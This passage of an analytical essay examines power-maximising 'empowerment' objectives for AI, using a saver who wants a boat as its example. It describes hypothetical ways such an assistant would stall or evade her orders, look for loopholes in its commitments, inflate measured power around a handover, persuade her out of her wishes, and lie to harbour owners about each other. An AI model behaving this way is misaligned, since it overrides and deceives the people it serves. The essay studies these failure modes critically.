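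This result doesn't solve the problem with the boat. The proof describes the policy that the system commits to in two ways, as the one that maximises long-term power from the start and as the one the system would follow without a commitment. These are usually the same policy, but they differ in the saver's case. From the start, the best policy is to honour her orders, but an uncommitted assistant would keep putting them off. If the assistant committed to what it would do anyway, it would be promising to delay. She could then plan better, for instance by not relying on it to buy a boat, but she would have no more control over her money.

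The case for obedience therefore depends on someone making the AI's commitment to follow orders binding before the person chooses. The AI might do this itself if it could, since following orders looks best at that stage. Designers could also build the restriction in, which would be safer than relying on the AI to bind itself in time. Either way, the restriction must hold against a system that will later have a reason to get around it, and a more capable system would presumably be better at finding loopholes. For example, it might remain willing to pay for the boat, as promised, but first persuade the seller to withdraw the offer.

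### Taking an order as evidence

The assistant has a reason to delay because Heitzig and Potham deliberately designed the system to form no beliefs about a person's actual goals. After the saver has ordered the boat and confirmed it, someone who knew her would conclude that she wants it, but her assistant still gives as much weight to keeping the bakery possible as to getting her the boat.

Near the end of their paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the system does learn. It would weight each possible goal by how likely she is to have it, rather than equally, and update the weights as it observed her. They don't apply this to the confirmation example. To do so, suppose the boat and the bakery are equally likely at first and she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. After one order for the boat, the probability that she wants it is 90%, and after two it is 98.8%.

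With ζ = 2, the system now compares weighted sums of C². If it buys the boat after one order, the sum is 0.90. If it asks her to confirm first, the sum is about 0.95, so it asks. After the second order, buying the boat gives 0.988. Any further delay gives at most 0.99², or about 0.980, because she has to wait at least one more step for whatever she wants, so the system buys the boat. It asks once and then obeys, as in the original example, but without a commitment that requires it to obey.

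The calculation assumes that she wants one of two things and won't change her mind. It also depends on how patient she is. A more patient saver loses less by waiting, so the system would require stronger evidence before it acted. Still, the calculation gives the assistant a more natural reason to obey than a promise does. The assistant pays because it has learned that she wants the boat, so keeping the bakery possible is worth little to her.

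This solution gives up part of empowerment's appeal, because the system still has to form beliefs about what people want. But an order is much easier to interpret than a lifetime of behaviour, and the assistant doesn't need to know the saver's goals until she gives one. However, an order doesn't always show what a person would want on reflection. If the saver orders the boat after three glasses of wine, an assistant that takes her at her word will buy it, unless its model of her mistakes accounts for the wine.

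## Deadlines, discount rates and handover schedules

When the saver orders her boat, she tells the assistant that she has finished saving. Until then, the assistant has to choose how far ahead to look, and that choice affects what she can do in the meantime. Cannell's claim for power covers only what people want in the long term. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* puts the start of the long term at some "reasonable future time cutoff". Zhao doubted that anyone could set this cutoff well. The system is short-sighted if the cutoff is too short, and never lets people spend their money if it is too long. A fixed cutoff also causes trouble for choices close to it. He thought the cutoff might have to vary with circumstances, which would be hard to build.

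Suppose the saver is considering a $5,000 bookkeeping course that would raise her income by $1,500 a year. She would be $500 behind after three years and $1,000 ahead after four. An assistant that looks three years ahead would advise against the course. One that looks ahead to the start of 2040 would recommend it at the start of 2036 but oppose it a year later, though the course would be just as useful to her. Moving the cutoff to 2080 would remove this problem for now, but the assistant might then find a more profitable use for every dollar she wanted to spend on enjoying herself.

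### Adding up power over time

Heitzig and Potham avoid a cutoff by counting every future period and giving later ones less weight. Their long-term measure is

L = −log₂ [average over possible futures of (sum over u of γ_r^u × 2^(−ηP_u))^ρ]

Here P_u is people's combined power u periods from now, and γ_r is the system's discount factor, which can differ from the saver's. The term 2^(−ηP) shrinks as power grows, so the sum measures powerlessness, and the minus sign makes the score higher when powerlessness is lower. The parameters η (eta) and ρ (rho) set how strongly L penalises uneven power over time and uncertainty, respectively.

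A two-year example shows the effect of η. Suppose η and ρ are both 1, there is no discounting, and the saver is the only person in the model. If she has 3 bits of power in both years, L is 2. If she has 5 bits in one year and 1 bit in the other, in either order, L is only 0.91, although the average is the same. With 1 bit in one year, L cannot exceed 1, however much power she has in the other.

Heitzig and Potham chose this aversion to unevenness because they want the system to even out people's power over time. Their axioms also allow a plain discounted sum of power, which neither penalises nor rewards unevenness, and a version that rewards it.

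The discount factor γ_r determines how much a distant loss matters. Suppose the saver would have 3 bits in every future year, but an event permanently reduces this to 2. If the loss starts now, L falls by 1 bit whatever the discount factor. If it starts in 30 years, L falls by 0.80 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 and by 0.06 bits with 0.9. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore work now to prevent the later loss, while one with 0.9 would make little effort to prevent it.

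Heitzig and Potham write that a delay leaves the system's relative preferences unchanged because it subtracts the same amount from every option's score. This is true when the delay scales down every term in the sum equally, but not in this example, where 30 ordinary years come first and shrink the difference between the options' scores.

### The price of a smaller boat

Suppose the saver now wants a second-hand boat that costs $5,000, a tenth of her savings. To measure in bits how much power she would lose by buying it, assume that her power is log₂ of her wealth, so each doubling of her money adds one bit. Heitzig and Potham do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas under this assumption.

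If an assistant's objective counts only her power on one future date, when it will hand over the money, then buying the boat leaves her with 90% of her savings and reduces that power by log₂(100/90) = 0.152 bits. Interest doesn't change this. At 5% a year for 20 years, $50,000 grows to about $132,700 and $45,000 to about $119,400, and the ratio is still 100 to 90. On this assumption, a distant handover date makes the assistant no more reluctant to spend than a near one.

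If the assistant adds up her power over all future periods, her total loss becomes 0.152/(1 − γ) bits, where 0.152 bits is the loss in each period and γ is the discount factor.

| How the assistant counts future power | Price of the boat (bits) |
|---|---|
| On one handover date, however distant | 0.152 |
| Plain sum, discount factor 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Plain sum, discount factor 0.99 | 15 |
| L, with η = ρ = 1 and any discount factor | 0.152 |

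The last row differs because L takes a logarithm after adding up the periods. A permanent 10% loss that starts now multiplies every term in the sum by the same factor, so L falls by ηρ × 0.152 bits whatever the discount rate. A stronger aversion to uneven power makes L fall further.

The jump from 1.5 to 15 bits is less dramatic than it looks. A more patient assistant gives more weight to every lasting gain or loss, so the larger scale cancels out when it compares one permanent change in power with another. The scale does matter when the assistant weighs power against something else, such as her enjoyment, or when the system sometimes chooses a lower-scoring action. With the parameter β_r at 5 and a single chance to buy the boat, a system that would lose 0.152 bits by buying it would still buy it 37% of the time. At a loss of 1.5 bits it would buy it about 0.5% of the time, and at 15 bits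 practically never.

These results depend heavily on the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power might instead rise in direct proportion to money, if a person can pay other people to make independent choices in her favour. Spending $5,000 today would then reduce her power in 20 years' time by as much as losing about $13,300 at that point, and the power she loses by buying the boat would grow the later the handover date. In a plain sum with a discount factor of 0.99, the loss would have no limit, because 5% growth outpaces the discounting. This is the hoarding that Zhao feared. But the logarithm also has an absurd consequence, because she would lose infinitely many bits of power by spending her last dollar, so a usable measure would have to include her income, skills and friends.

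On either assumption, the boat appears in the calculation only as a loss. Discounting shrinks this loss in a plain sum, but no discount factor gives buying the boat a positive value. Even an assistant that looked just one period ahead would calculate a loss of 0.152 bits and no gain.

### Matching the saver's own impatience

This limits the benefit of Cannell's proposal to match the system's discount rate to the person's. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes the effect as giving up some long-term options or wealth for short-term options or wealth. Matching still helps in some cases. Suppose a plan would lower the saver's power by one bit for ten years and then raise it by one bit for good. An assistant that adds up her discounted power over time would accept the plan with a discount factor of 0.99 and refuse it with a factor of 0.9. If her own factor is 0.9, matching prevents the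 assistant from tying up her money for a decade against her wishes.

Matching doesn't get her the boat, though, because she wants to sail in it and the assistant values only options, whether they come soon or late. Matching would help if the assistant also had a learned estimate of how much she would enjoy the boat, because the purchase would then have to outweigh a loss of 1.5 bits instead of 15.

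She may also not have a single discount rate. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. No constant discount factor produces both choices. An assistant that copied her impatience on the day would help her spend money she had planned a month earlier to keep.

Mortality also affects the discount rate. Cannell notes that a person's power collapses at death, which limits how patient she should be. If the saver has a 1% chance of dying each year, an assistant with a discount factor of 0.99 should in effect use 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the loss of power from buying the boat, in a plain sum, falls from 15 bits to 7.6. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version of their measure with a separate discount factor for each person, which the system could base on life expectancy. An assistant that did this would be more willing to let a 90-year-old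 spend than a 20-year-old.

Cannell expects people to become more patient as they live longer and get better at predicting the future. A system that matched their patience would penalize spending more heavily each year. He also warns that too much discounting breaks the convergence between power and other goals, on which his whole argument depends. The discount factors that best suit his argument are therefore the ones under which the system would penalize spending most.

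Heitzig and Potham suggest a different use of L that avoids the difficulty. A system could help a person with her inferred goals, as in an assistance game, and treat power only as a limit. It could take any action if the expected future afterwards is at least as good as one in which people keep their present level of power forever.

This rule can allow the saver to spend a large share of her money at once. Suppose her money grows by 5% a year, her power is log₂ of her wealth, and η and ρ are 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, she could immediately spend up to $15,000 of her $50,000, because later growth makes up for the loss. A discount factor of 0.99 gives that growth more weight, so she could spend up to $41,250. If her money earned nothing, she could not spend any of it.

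A weakness of the rule is that it starts again from her new level after each purchase. Once she was down to $8,750, it would let her spend most of that too. The assistant could avoid running down her savings this way only if it predicted her later purchases when it approved the first.

### Gathered on Monday, handed over on Tuesday

Byrnes described an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to a person to use for the rest of her life. He considered this good, but couldn't see how the time limits in the empowerment formula would produce this result, or how the formula would distinguish it from the AI spending Monday brainwashing her to seek power.

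All of the measures reward gathering resources, but giving them away on Tuesday is harder to explain. When ρ = 1, L is recursive: today's score combines today's power with a discounted version of tomorrow's score, and the same rule applies every day. If the $5,000 boat means a loss of 0.152 bits on Monday, it means the same loss on Tuesday, so the assistant has as much reason to go on gathering as it had the day before.

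To get the good version, designers would have to write Tuesday into the objective, so that the assistant counted her power on Tuesday morning and nothing later. Buying a boat on Tuesday afternoon would then not lower the assistant's score.

A chess program that can't search to the end of a game similarly scores the position where its search stops, for instance by counting the pieces. The piece count stands in for the rest of the game, just as her power on Tuesday stands in for the rest of her life. The program will still give up pieces to win, because it ranks checkmate above any number of pieces once checkmate is within range of its search, but an empowerment objective includes no outcome that outranks power.

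### What economists know about waiting

Economists have studied when to stop accumulating in several settings, and their results show which parts of the case for empowerment are sound. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered a planner who must move an economy from one mix of capital goods to another. If there is enough time, the best plan soon gets close to the path of fastest balanced growth, stays near it for most of the period, and leaves it towards the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem because that path is like a fast road.

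This supports Cannell's view that planners with different goals act much alike in the middle of their plans. But the planner in the theorem knows when the plan ends and what the final mix should be, and the right time to leave the turnpike depends on that mix. If opening a bakery takes three years, the saver has to start work on it three years before she wants it open, whether she has been saving for 10 years or 40.

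A result about financial options resembles the assistant's behaviour more closely. A *call option* is the right to buy a share at a set price. Robert Merton's *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (1973) showed that if the share pays no dividend, the holder should never use the option before it expires.

Suppose an investor has an option to buy a share for $100 at any time in the next year, and the share trades at $120. Using the option today gains her $20. If interest is 5%, she needs to set aside only $95.24 now to pay $100 in a year, so the option is worth at least $24.76. It also protects her if the share falls below $100. If she needs cash today, she does better to sell the option than to use it.

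Dividends can reverse the result, because the holder of an option doesn't receive them. Sailing is like a dividend from the saver's boat, and she misses a summer of it for each year she waits. An assistant that measures only her power doesn't count those missed summers, so it treats the boat as a share without dividends.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher give the best justification for making someone wait. They studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness, where nobody can later undo the development. Waiting has extra value if people will learn something before they have to choose, and economists now call this extra value *quasi-option value*.

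Suppose the saver values the boat at 60 on her own scale. The bakery is worth 100 to her if she turns out to like baking for a living and 0 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Buying the boat now gives her 60. If she first spends a month working in a bakery, she is equally likely to choose the bakery or the boat, for an average of 80. If she waited without learning anything, she would still buy the boat and get 60. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 20, and she should wait if the month's drawbacks add up to less than that on her scale.

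When the month is over, she knows what she wants and the quasi-option value is zero. But her power remains 1 bit, because she can still choose either option. An assistant that tracked quasi-option value could determine when to stop protecting her options, but it would need some information about what she values and what she still has to learn.

### Five ways to schedule a handover

Designers who want to keep the power objective could impose a handover from outside. None of the works discussed here compares possible schedules, and no experiment has tested them, so the comparison below is inferred from how the measures work. It assumes that the saver is 40 and that, except where noted in the table, the assistant stops counting her power at handover.

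| Schedule | Before handover | At handover | After handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, her 60th birthday | Resists purchases that would leave her with less on the day | Inflates whatever it measures that day | Has no reason to protect her |
| A rolling window, always 20 years ahead | Resists purchases every day | Handover never comes | Handover never comes |
| Instalments of $5,000 a year | Protects the money it still holds | Has a small reason to inflate the figures each year | Goes on protecting the rest until the last instalment |
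| A condition, savings of $100,000 | Hurries or stalls, depending on how handover affects its score | May meet the condition in name only | Has no reason to protect her |
| A date she sets and can move | Resists purchases and has a reason to talk her into waiting | Has less time to inflate the figures if she gives short notice | Has no reason to protect her unless she can hand control back |

The rolling window fails outright because the day the assistant prepares for is always 20 years away and so never arrives.

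A fixed date does arrive, but the saver may have to wait years for it. If she wants the $5,000 boat at 45, the assistant will resist until she is 60, and she will miss 15 summers of sailing. It will oppose a purchase the day before her 60th birthday and accept the same purchase the day after. Instalments reduce this problem for small purchases, since the first $5,000 would buy the boat. They help less with large ones, because she would need ten instalments to pay for a $50,000 bakery. The assistant must also stop counting an instalment after paying it out, or it will have the same reason as before to resist what she does with the money.

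On the day of the handover, the assistant gains from anything that raises her measured power, even if it leaves her worse off later. If it measures cash, it could borrow $50,000 in her name and record one more bit of power. If it measures cash minus debts, it could cancel her insurance and put off repairs to her roof. Goal-attainment capability would make these tricks less rewarding, because it estimates what she could achieve from that day on, and a large debt or a leaking roof makes most goals harder to reach. But that estimate also depends on what the assistant will do after the handover. If its model wrongly includes continued protection from the assistant, it will overstate the power she is being given.

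An assistant that no longer counts her power has no reason to stop a fraudulent transfer the morning after her birthday, and someone who has relied on it for 20 years may be poor at spotting fraud herself. Heitzig and Potham suggest a precaution against a related danger, that the system breaks down. Its model could include a small chance of failure at every step, which would give it a reason not to make people too dependent on it. The same precaution would help with a planned handover, as long as the assistant counted her power in the years after it. Designers could then tell it to prepare her to manage alone, but counting those years would also bring back its reason to discourage her from spending.

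A schedule based on a condition creates a similar conflict. Suppose the handover happens when the saver's $50,000 reaches $100,000, which would take about 14 years at 5% interest. If the assistant also counts her power after the handover and expects her to buy a boat as soon as she can, it does better by holding her savings just below the target forever. If its designers offer it a bonus for reaching the target, it has a reason to borrow or take risks to get there sooner. They would have to make it indifferent to the handover, which would mean adjusting its incentives whenever her plans changed.

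Some goals also take longer than a schedule allows. If the handover comes at 60 and a bakery takes three years to open, she will be 63 when it opens. A woman who wants to have a child can't wait until 60. The assistant could release money early for slow projects, but it would first have to identify the project she had in mind.

She may also die before the date. If her chance of dying is 1% each year, she has an 18% chance of dying before 60 and never getting to use the money. Instalments would limit the loss. The assistant also has a reason to keep her alive until the handover. This helps her when she needs a doctor, but it could also lead the assistant to discourage her from taking risks she wants to take, such as sailing across an ocean.

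L adds up powerlessness over all future periods, so a future that ends early has a shorter sum and can get a better score. Suppose the saver has 3 bits, the discount factor is 0.99, and η and ρ are 1. L is −3.6 if she lives on indefinitely, but rises to −0.2 if she dies next year and the model ends there. It falls, to −6.6, only if the model continues after her death with endless periods in which she has no power. In one of their examples, Heitzig and Potham model the destruction of the system this way, as a state that repeats for ever. Designers would have to do the same for a person's death.

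A date that the saver sets herself avoids several of these problems. She could bring it forward if good premises for a bakery came up, and put it back if she fell ill. Traders distinguish between options that can be used only on the last day and options that can be used at any time until then. The flexible kind is never worth less, because its holder can always wait until the last day, but Merton showed that it isn't worth more either when there are no dividends. An assistant that ignores her missed summers would therefore see little value in letting her move the date.

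Her control over the date also depends on the assistant's willingness to honour it, which is the same commitment problem that any other order raises. And a fraudster could try to persuade her to unlock money that would otherwise stay locked until she is 60. Paying part of the money in instalments and letting her choose the date for the rest would probably suit her best. The instalments would give her some use of the money even if she chose badly, and she would miss less if she waited too long.

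### Letting people decide later

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might hand over power without a schedule. He imagines a future in which people exist as software. The AI might then conclude that giving them all its computing resources would empower them most, and that it no longer had a reason to exist. He warns that it might first want to influence what those people were like, in ways we would dislike. He also suggests that once an AI has made people powerful enough, its wishes may no longer matter.

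This amounts to a conditional handover, in which the AI would step down once it judged that people could maintain their power better without it. People who planned to use up much of their power would fail this test, however wisely they meant to use it. Cannell's other suggestion is more promising because it doesn't require the AI's approval. But it requires people to become powerful relative to the AI, and an objective that counts only human power doesn't guarantee that.

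Other proposals also separate gaining power from using it, but leave its use to people. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers whether people with AI on their side could compete with an AI that has goals of its own. The assumption is that people could copy that AI's strategies and so gain a similar share of influence over the long-run future. Christiano wants this influence to be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

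This resembles Cannell's advice for the early stages, but the AI has a different objective. Christiano generally uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operators want. Such an AI gathers influence on their behalf and has no separate reason to continue once they have decided how to use that influence, whereas an AI whose own objective is human power does have a reason to continue.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, applies a similar sequence to humanity. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to a low level, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. He calls the middle stage the Long Reflection. Like the handover at $100,000, it depends on a condition rather than a date, and people could disagree for centuries about whether they had met it.

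Arrow and Fisher's analysis suggests that such a delay is worthwhile only when the choice is hard to undo and people are still learning things that could change it. Both conditions seem to hold for decisions that would settle the long-run future, such as who controls resources beyond Earth. The delay would burden the people alive during it, many of whom would die before it ended. Ord expects them to carry on with other projects, which would reduce that burden. The saver could buy her boat during a Long Reflection, because her purchase would leave humanity's larger choices open.

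## Changing what people want, and overruling them for their own good

An assistant committed to carrying out every order can still keep the saver's money in the bank by making sure she never orders it to spend the money. If it persuades her over the winter that she doesn't really want a boat, it breaks no promise, and her measured power stays the same. If she has four ways to use the money, she has 2 bits of power each year until she spends it. If she never does, that adds up to 20 bits in a plain sum with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, so an assistant that could change her mind in a few conversations would have a strong reason to do it.

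### Different people, one set of values

Steiner expected a power-maximising AI to go much further than boats. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he wrote that it would try to "convince me or rewrite me into just wanting to be very powerful". The result would be the same whether the AI started with an ordinary human, a sadist or a paperclip maximiser (a stock example of an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips). Steiner accepts that his values will change as he reflects on them, but he objects to a process whose result doesn't depend on the values he started with.

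Cannell answered that evolution has pushed all organisms towards leaving descendants, yet they have not all ended up alike. He also reversed Steiner's comparison with rivers that end in the same ocean. The future branches, he wrote, so the water flows away from the ocean, and each person's path to power depends on where she starts. These answers show that people who seek power could lead varied lives. But if two women have the same savings, health and friends, and one dreams of a boat and the other of a bakery, the best path to power is the same for both. The difference in what they want, which is what Steiner wanted to protect, has no effect on that path.

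Byrnes objected that the values least connected to power, which Cannell expects to change anyway, determine what the future contains. The future could contain matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, paperclips, or a varied society, and power is useful for building any of them. Byrnes doesn't mind if values drift, as long as the drift "carries the torch of human values into the future" and doesn't delete them or replace them at random.

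Cannell expects a varied society in any case. He thinks people who exist as software will compete for resources, and that this competition will favour power-related values whether or not an AI encourages them. He thinks the values that don't serve power nearly all concern sex, and he accepts that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction. His prediction about competition may be right, but it doesn't show that the result would be good, and an AI that made people rich and secure could weaken the competition. Sex also seems too narrow an exception, since the protester tied to her tree and the novelist whose book may never sell both give up power for other reasons.

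### Reasons the system might leave her alone

Byrnes worried that an AI might spend Monday brainwashing someone to seek power. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than she is would do better to gather the resources itself. This is a good answer about gathering resources, since a system that can earn her a million dollars gains little by training her to earn a few thousand more. Her purchases would also reduce her power less as she grew richer. If her power is log₂ of her wealth, a $50,000 boat lowers it by only about 0.0014 bits when she has $50 million.

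But the reply works only if persuading her would take effort away from something more useful. An assistant that talks to her every day can persuade her with almost no effort, and Cannell's post describes influencing people with "some clever words" as an easy option. Wealth also does little to protect her when she wants something that takes time, because raising a child takes years however rich she is. Cannell himself expects the reply to hold only until people can copy their minds into computers. After that, the AI might gain more by improving human minds than by improving itself. He argues that such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because power serves almost any goal. By that reasoning, removing the saver's wish for a bakery would also be in her interest, since she could then keep saving.

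Cannell's other defence is that the system has to preserve the person's identity. To measure her power in ten years, it must first find her in its forecast of the world, so a plan that replaced her with someone else would add nothing to her score. When a commenter feared that the objective could leave people "half-preserved and horrifically mutilated", Cannell answered that this would be a failure to recognise the future person. The defence therefore depends heavily on how the system recognises her, which he conceded was much of the challenge.

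Steiner agreed that designers could reasonably require the system to preserve identity, but he pointed out that the system would treat this as a constraint. It would still search for the plan that gave her the most power, and would change her as far as the constraint allowed. The grid-world experiments identify an agent by its inputs and outputs. By that standard, she would be the same woman as long as she had the same eyes and hands, even if the system changed what she wanted.

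A stricter test might compare ten of her character traits and require eight to stay the same. The assistant could then change two, and would gain most by changing those that lead her to spend the most, perhaps her love of the sea and her generosity to her niece. Requiring all ten to stay the same would prevent this, but it would also give the assistant a reason to stop her from changing on her own, since she might fail the test if she fell in love or took up a religion.

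Cannell accepted a milder version of Steiner's claim. He wrote that without some way of preserving identity, the AI would have an incentive to erase the differences between a person and the most patient version of her. In his view, it might change her discount rate but would have no reason to change her long-term goals. This reply relies on his claim that patient people all seek power, whatever their goals, which isn't true of someone who wants a bakery.

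A change in patience alone could also stop her from spending. Suppose a dollar buys her the same enjoyment whenever she spends it, and her savings grow by 5% a year. If she saves $100 for a year, it grows to $105. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 105 × 0.9 = $94.50 to her today, so she spends the money now. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth $103.95, so she waits. She faces the same comparison every year, so she never buys the boat, even though she still wants it.

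### How the measures treat a change of heart

Channel capacity doesn't depend on what she wants, so changing her wishes doesn't affect today's score. The change matters only through what she does later, so an assistant that adds up her future power gains whenever the change makes her spend less. The effective empowerment of Myers and colleagues has a different flaw. It gives a woman who always keeps her money a score of zero, so an assistant that maximised it would gain by making her fickle.

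Heitzig and Potham's system does better here. Because it considers every possible goal, it has no obvious way to count turning a sailor into a saver as a gain. If the change made her so cautious that she could no longer bring herself to buy a boat, the system would count that as a loss, because she would be less able to achieve that goal.

Learning her goals was the most natural way to make the system obey her orders, but it removes some of this protection. Suppose the system thinks she is equally likely to want the boat, with a capability of 0.9, or the bakery, with a capability of 0.4. With ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.485. If the system talks her into wanting only the boat, the sum rises to 0.81, a gain of 0.74 bits. It could instead make the bakery easier to achieve, but talking her out of it might take much less work. Designers could have the system keep using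 the weights from before the conversation, but it would then also ignore changes of mind she had for reasons of her own.

Power can also be defined so that manipulation counts as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. By this definition, manipulating the saver into giving up her boat would disempower her even though she kept her 2 bits. A change in her behaviour, even the loss of a skill, wouldn't count in itself. The definition seems closer to what people fear about brainwashing. But to apply it, an assistant would have to judge which of her values are authentic, and avoiding judgements about her values was a large part of empowerment's appeal.

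### The fence on the stairs

Some interference with a person's choices is justified. Parents put a fence at the top of the stairs even if their toddler wants it gone. Suppose she could reach 16 places with the stairs open and 8 with the fence up, so the fence takes away 1 bit. If, without the fence, she has a one in a thousand chance of a disabling fall each day, her chance of one within a year is about 31%. An assistant that looked only a day ahead would take the fence down, while one that considered her whole life would leave it up until she could manage the stairs. Electrical sockets that cover live wires have the same justification. An adult might ask for a limit on her own access to an addictive drug, because addiction would take away more of her power than the limit would.

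The toddler doesn't know that she could fall down the stairs. If the assistant measured her power by her own understanding of the world, the fence would only reduce it. The assistant could also increase her measured power by telling her that a lever opens a locked door, even if the lever did nothing. The assistant should therefore use its own, better model to predict what stairs and levers do.

The AI still needs to know what the toddler understands. If it assumed she would act on everything it knows, it would predict that she would be careful on the stairs, and the fence would again look like a pure loss. The case for the fence depends on accurately modeling both the stairs and her failure to understand them. Heitzig and Potham's measure can combine the two because it allows for her mistakes.

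The gap in knowledge between a highly capable AI and an adult might be as large as the gap between an adult and a toddler. Suppose the saver buys her boat and plans to cross an ocean alone, and the assistant estimates that she has a 2% chance of dying. If she thinks the chance is 0.1%, the assistant can tell her the real figure, and she may change her mind. If she already knows the figure and still wants to go, the remaining question is whether the voyage is worth the risk to her, which a better weather model can't answer. An assistant that maximises her power has no reason to treat these situations differently, since staying ashore gives her more power in both.

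One commenter under Cannell's post thought that a highly capable AI should never act on people without their permission. It could offer help as Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, did, by asking people whether they would like to try something. This rule would protect the sailor from force, and a toddler's parents could give permission for the fence. It would protect people less from persuasion, because anyone the AI had persuaded would willingly give permission.

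### Handing over dangerous things

Heitzig and Potham expect their system to be cautious about giving people the means to harm themselves. Having the means gives a person another option, but using them could take away most of her later power. The system would therefore provide them only if it believed she would most probably not harm herself. They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because their measure favours people with less power. They offer both expectations as hypotheses, without formal analysis.

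Their formulas give a rough idea of how sure the system would have to be. Suppose the saver is the only person in the model, has k reliable options, and asks for a motorbike that would give her one more. She will either crash immediately and permanently lose all her power, or never crash. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the system favours giving her the motorbike only if the chance of a crash is below 1/k². This limit falls as the system gives her more power, from 1 in 64 when she has 8 options to about one in a million when she has 1,024.

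### A decision to end one's life

This calculation leaves out what the person wants, so it treats an accident and a deliberate act alike. JenniferRM, a commenter under Cannell's post, described a case where the difference matters. She imagined deciding, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, that this life was not for her and that she wanted to end it, probably with a ceremony and some art. She asked how an AI designed to empower her would react.

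Cannell replied that an AI concerned only with her power would not want her to give up, though by then it might have made her powerful enough that its wishes no longer mattered. He added that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some such deaths, because they would hardly lower people's total power. This reasoning is troubling because the same objective would also give little weight to deaths that people had not chosen. Zhao worried about a person who wants to die but cannot, and who feels worse and worse.

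Cannell claimed that any fully aligned system would also prevent suicide, meaning a system that follows people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If he is right, the suicide case counts in favour of empowerment. His main example is Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted protection from this beforehand, and would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell thinks nearly everyone would rather end their suffering than their life if they believed they had the choice.

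This is a strong argument for offering treatment and for preventing deaths from treatable illness. It applies poorly to JenniferRM's case, because she describes a considered decision after a long life and mentions no illness. Cannell also holds that the earlier Bob's wish to live outweighs the later Bob's wish to die. As a general rule, this would mean that a person's earlier wishes outweigh every later change of mind.

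Cannell's other arguments are weaker. He imagines all the possible versions of Bob, including suicidal ones who prefer worlds without themselves. He notes that a system could satisfy both these and the rest by making sure that fewer suicidal versions ever exist. In practice this means preventing certain wishes from arising, which is close to what Steiner feared. Cannell also argues that wiser people become more patient and so converge on power, but elsewhere he grants that this convergence fails for people who want to die. Finally, he expects the majority's preference that others live to prevail, but the same reasoning would let a majority forbid any unpopular way of life.

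When Cannell remarked that humans usually try to prevent others from wanting to die, a commenter objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and, in the commenter's view, sometimes the moral choice. *Is it unethical to allow doctor assisted suicide for mental illness* (2024), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, listed Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain among the countries that allow physician-assisted suicide under certain circumstances. These laws show that some societies have considered the question and reached a different answer from Cannell's, so preventing every such death is a doubtful test of whether a system is aligned. They don't prove him wrong about what people would want on reflection, because he could reply that the laws respond to suffering that medicine can't yet relieve but a more advanced system could.

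An argument published by the BMJ relates more closely to empowerment. It holds that the legal option of assisted dying can support a person's control over her life even if she never uses it, because it frees her from the fear of being trapped and in pain. Heitzig and Potham's system would also count this option as power, but under their account of harmful means, the system would offer the option only to someone it expected not to use it.

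### False beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham also expect that their system might mislead people about each other. It would have a reason to do so when accurate beliefs lead people to act in ways that leave everyone with less power. Suppose the saver keeps her boat in a harbour with nine other owners. A sea wall would protect all their boats, but it needs eight contributions of $1,000, and each owner will pay only if she thinks the wall depends on her contribution. An AI could tell each owner that exactly seven others will pay. All ten would then pay and the wall would be built, but each would have believed something false. If the AI had truthfully told each owner that the other nine would pay, she would have kept her money.

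The same system has a reason to be honest about its plans, because people can attain more of their goals when they know what it will do. To discourage lies about other people, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty that grows with the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the system's model of how they behave. This would also encourage the system to share its model. But the penalty would have to outweigh the power that a lie creates, and if the model were wrong, the system would have a reason to spread the model's errors. Sharing the model could also mean telling the saver's neighbours things she would rather keep private.

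Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's power overall. Unless power is all that matters, that is not a reason to tolerate it. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, each owner's false belief disempowers her, even though the wall protects her boat. The proposed penalty also covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so it would not stop the assistant from misleading the saver about how much she would enjoy sailing.

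## Which values still have to be given to the system

Designers who choose power as an objective hope to avoid writing down what is good for people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the difficulty of writing it down with a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a rule that scores every possible future by the happiness in it, but programming languages have no term for happiness. If he defines it as pleasure, he must then define pleasure, and so on until he reaches terms that a computer can process. Bostrom called this the *value-loading problem*. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, called it the most important issue raised by superintelligence, because an extremely powerful agent will probably get what it wants.

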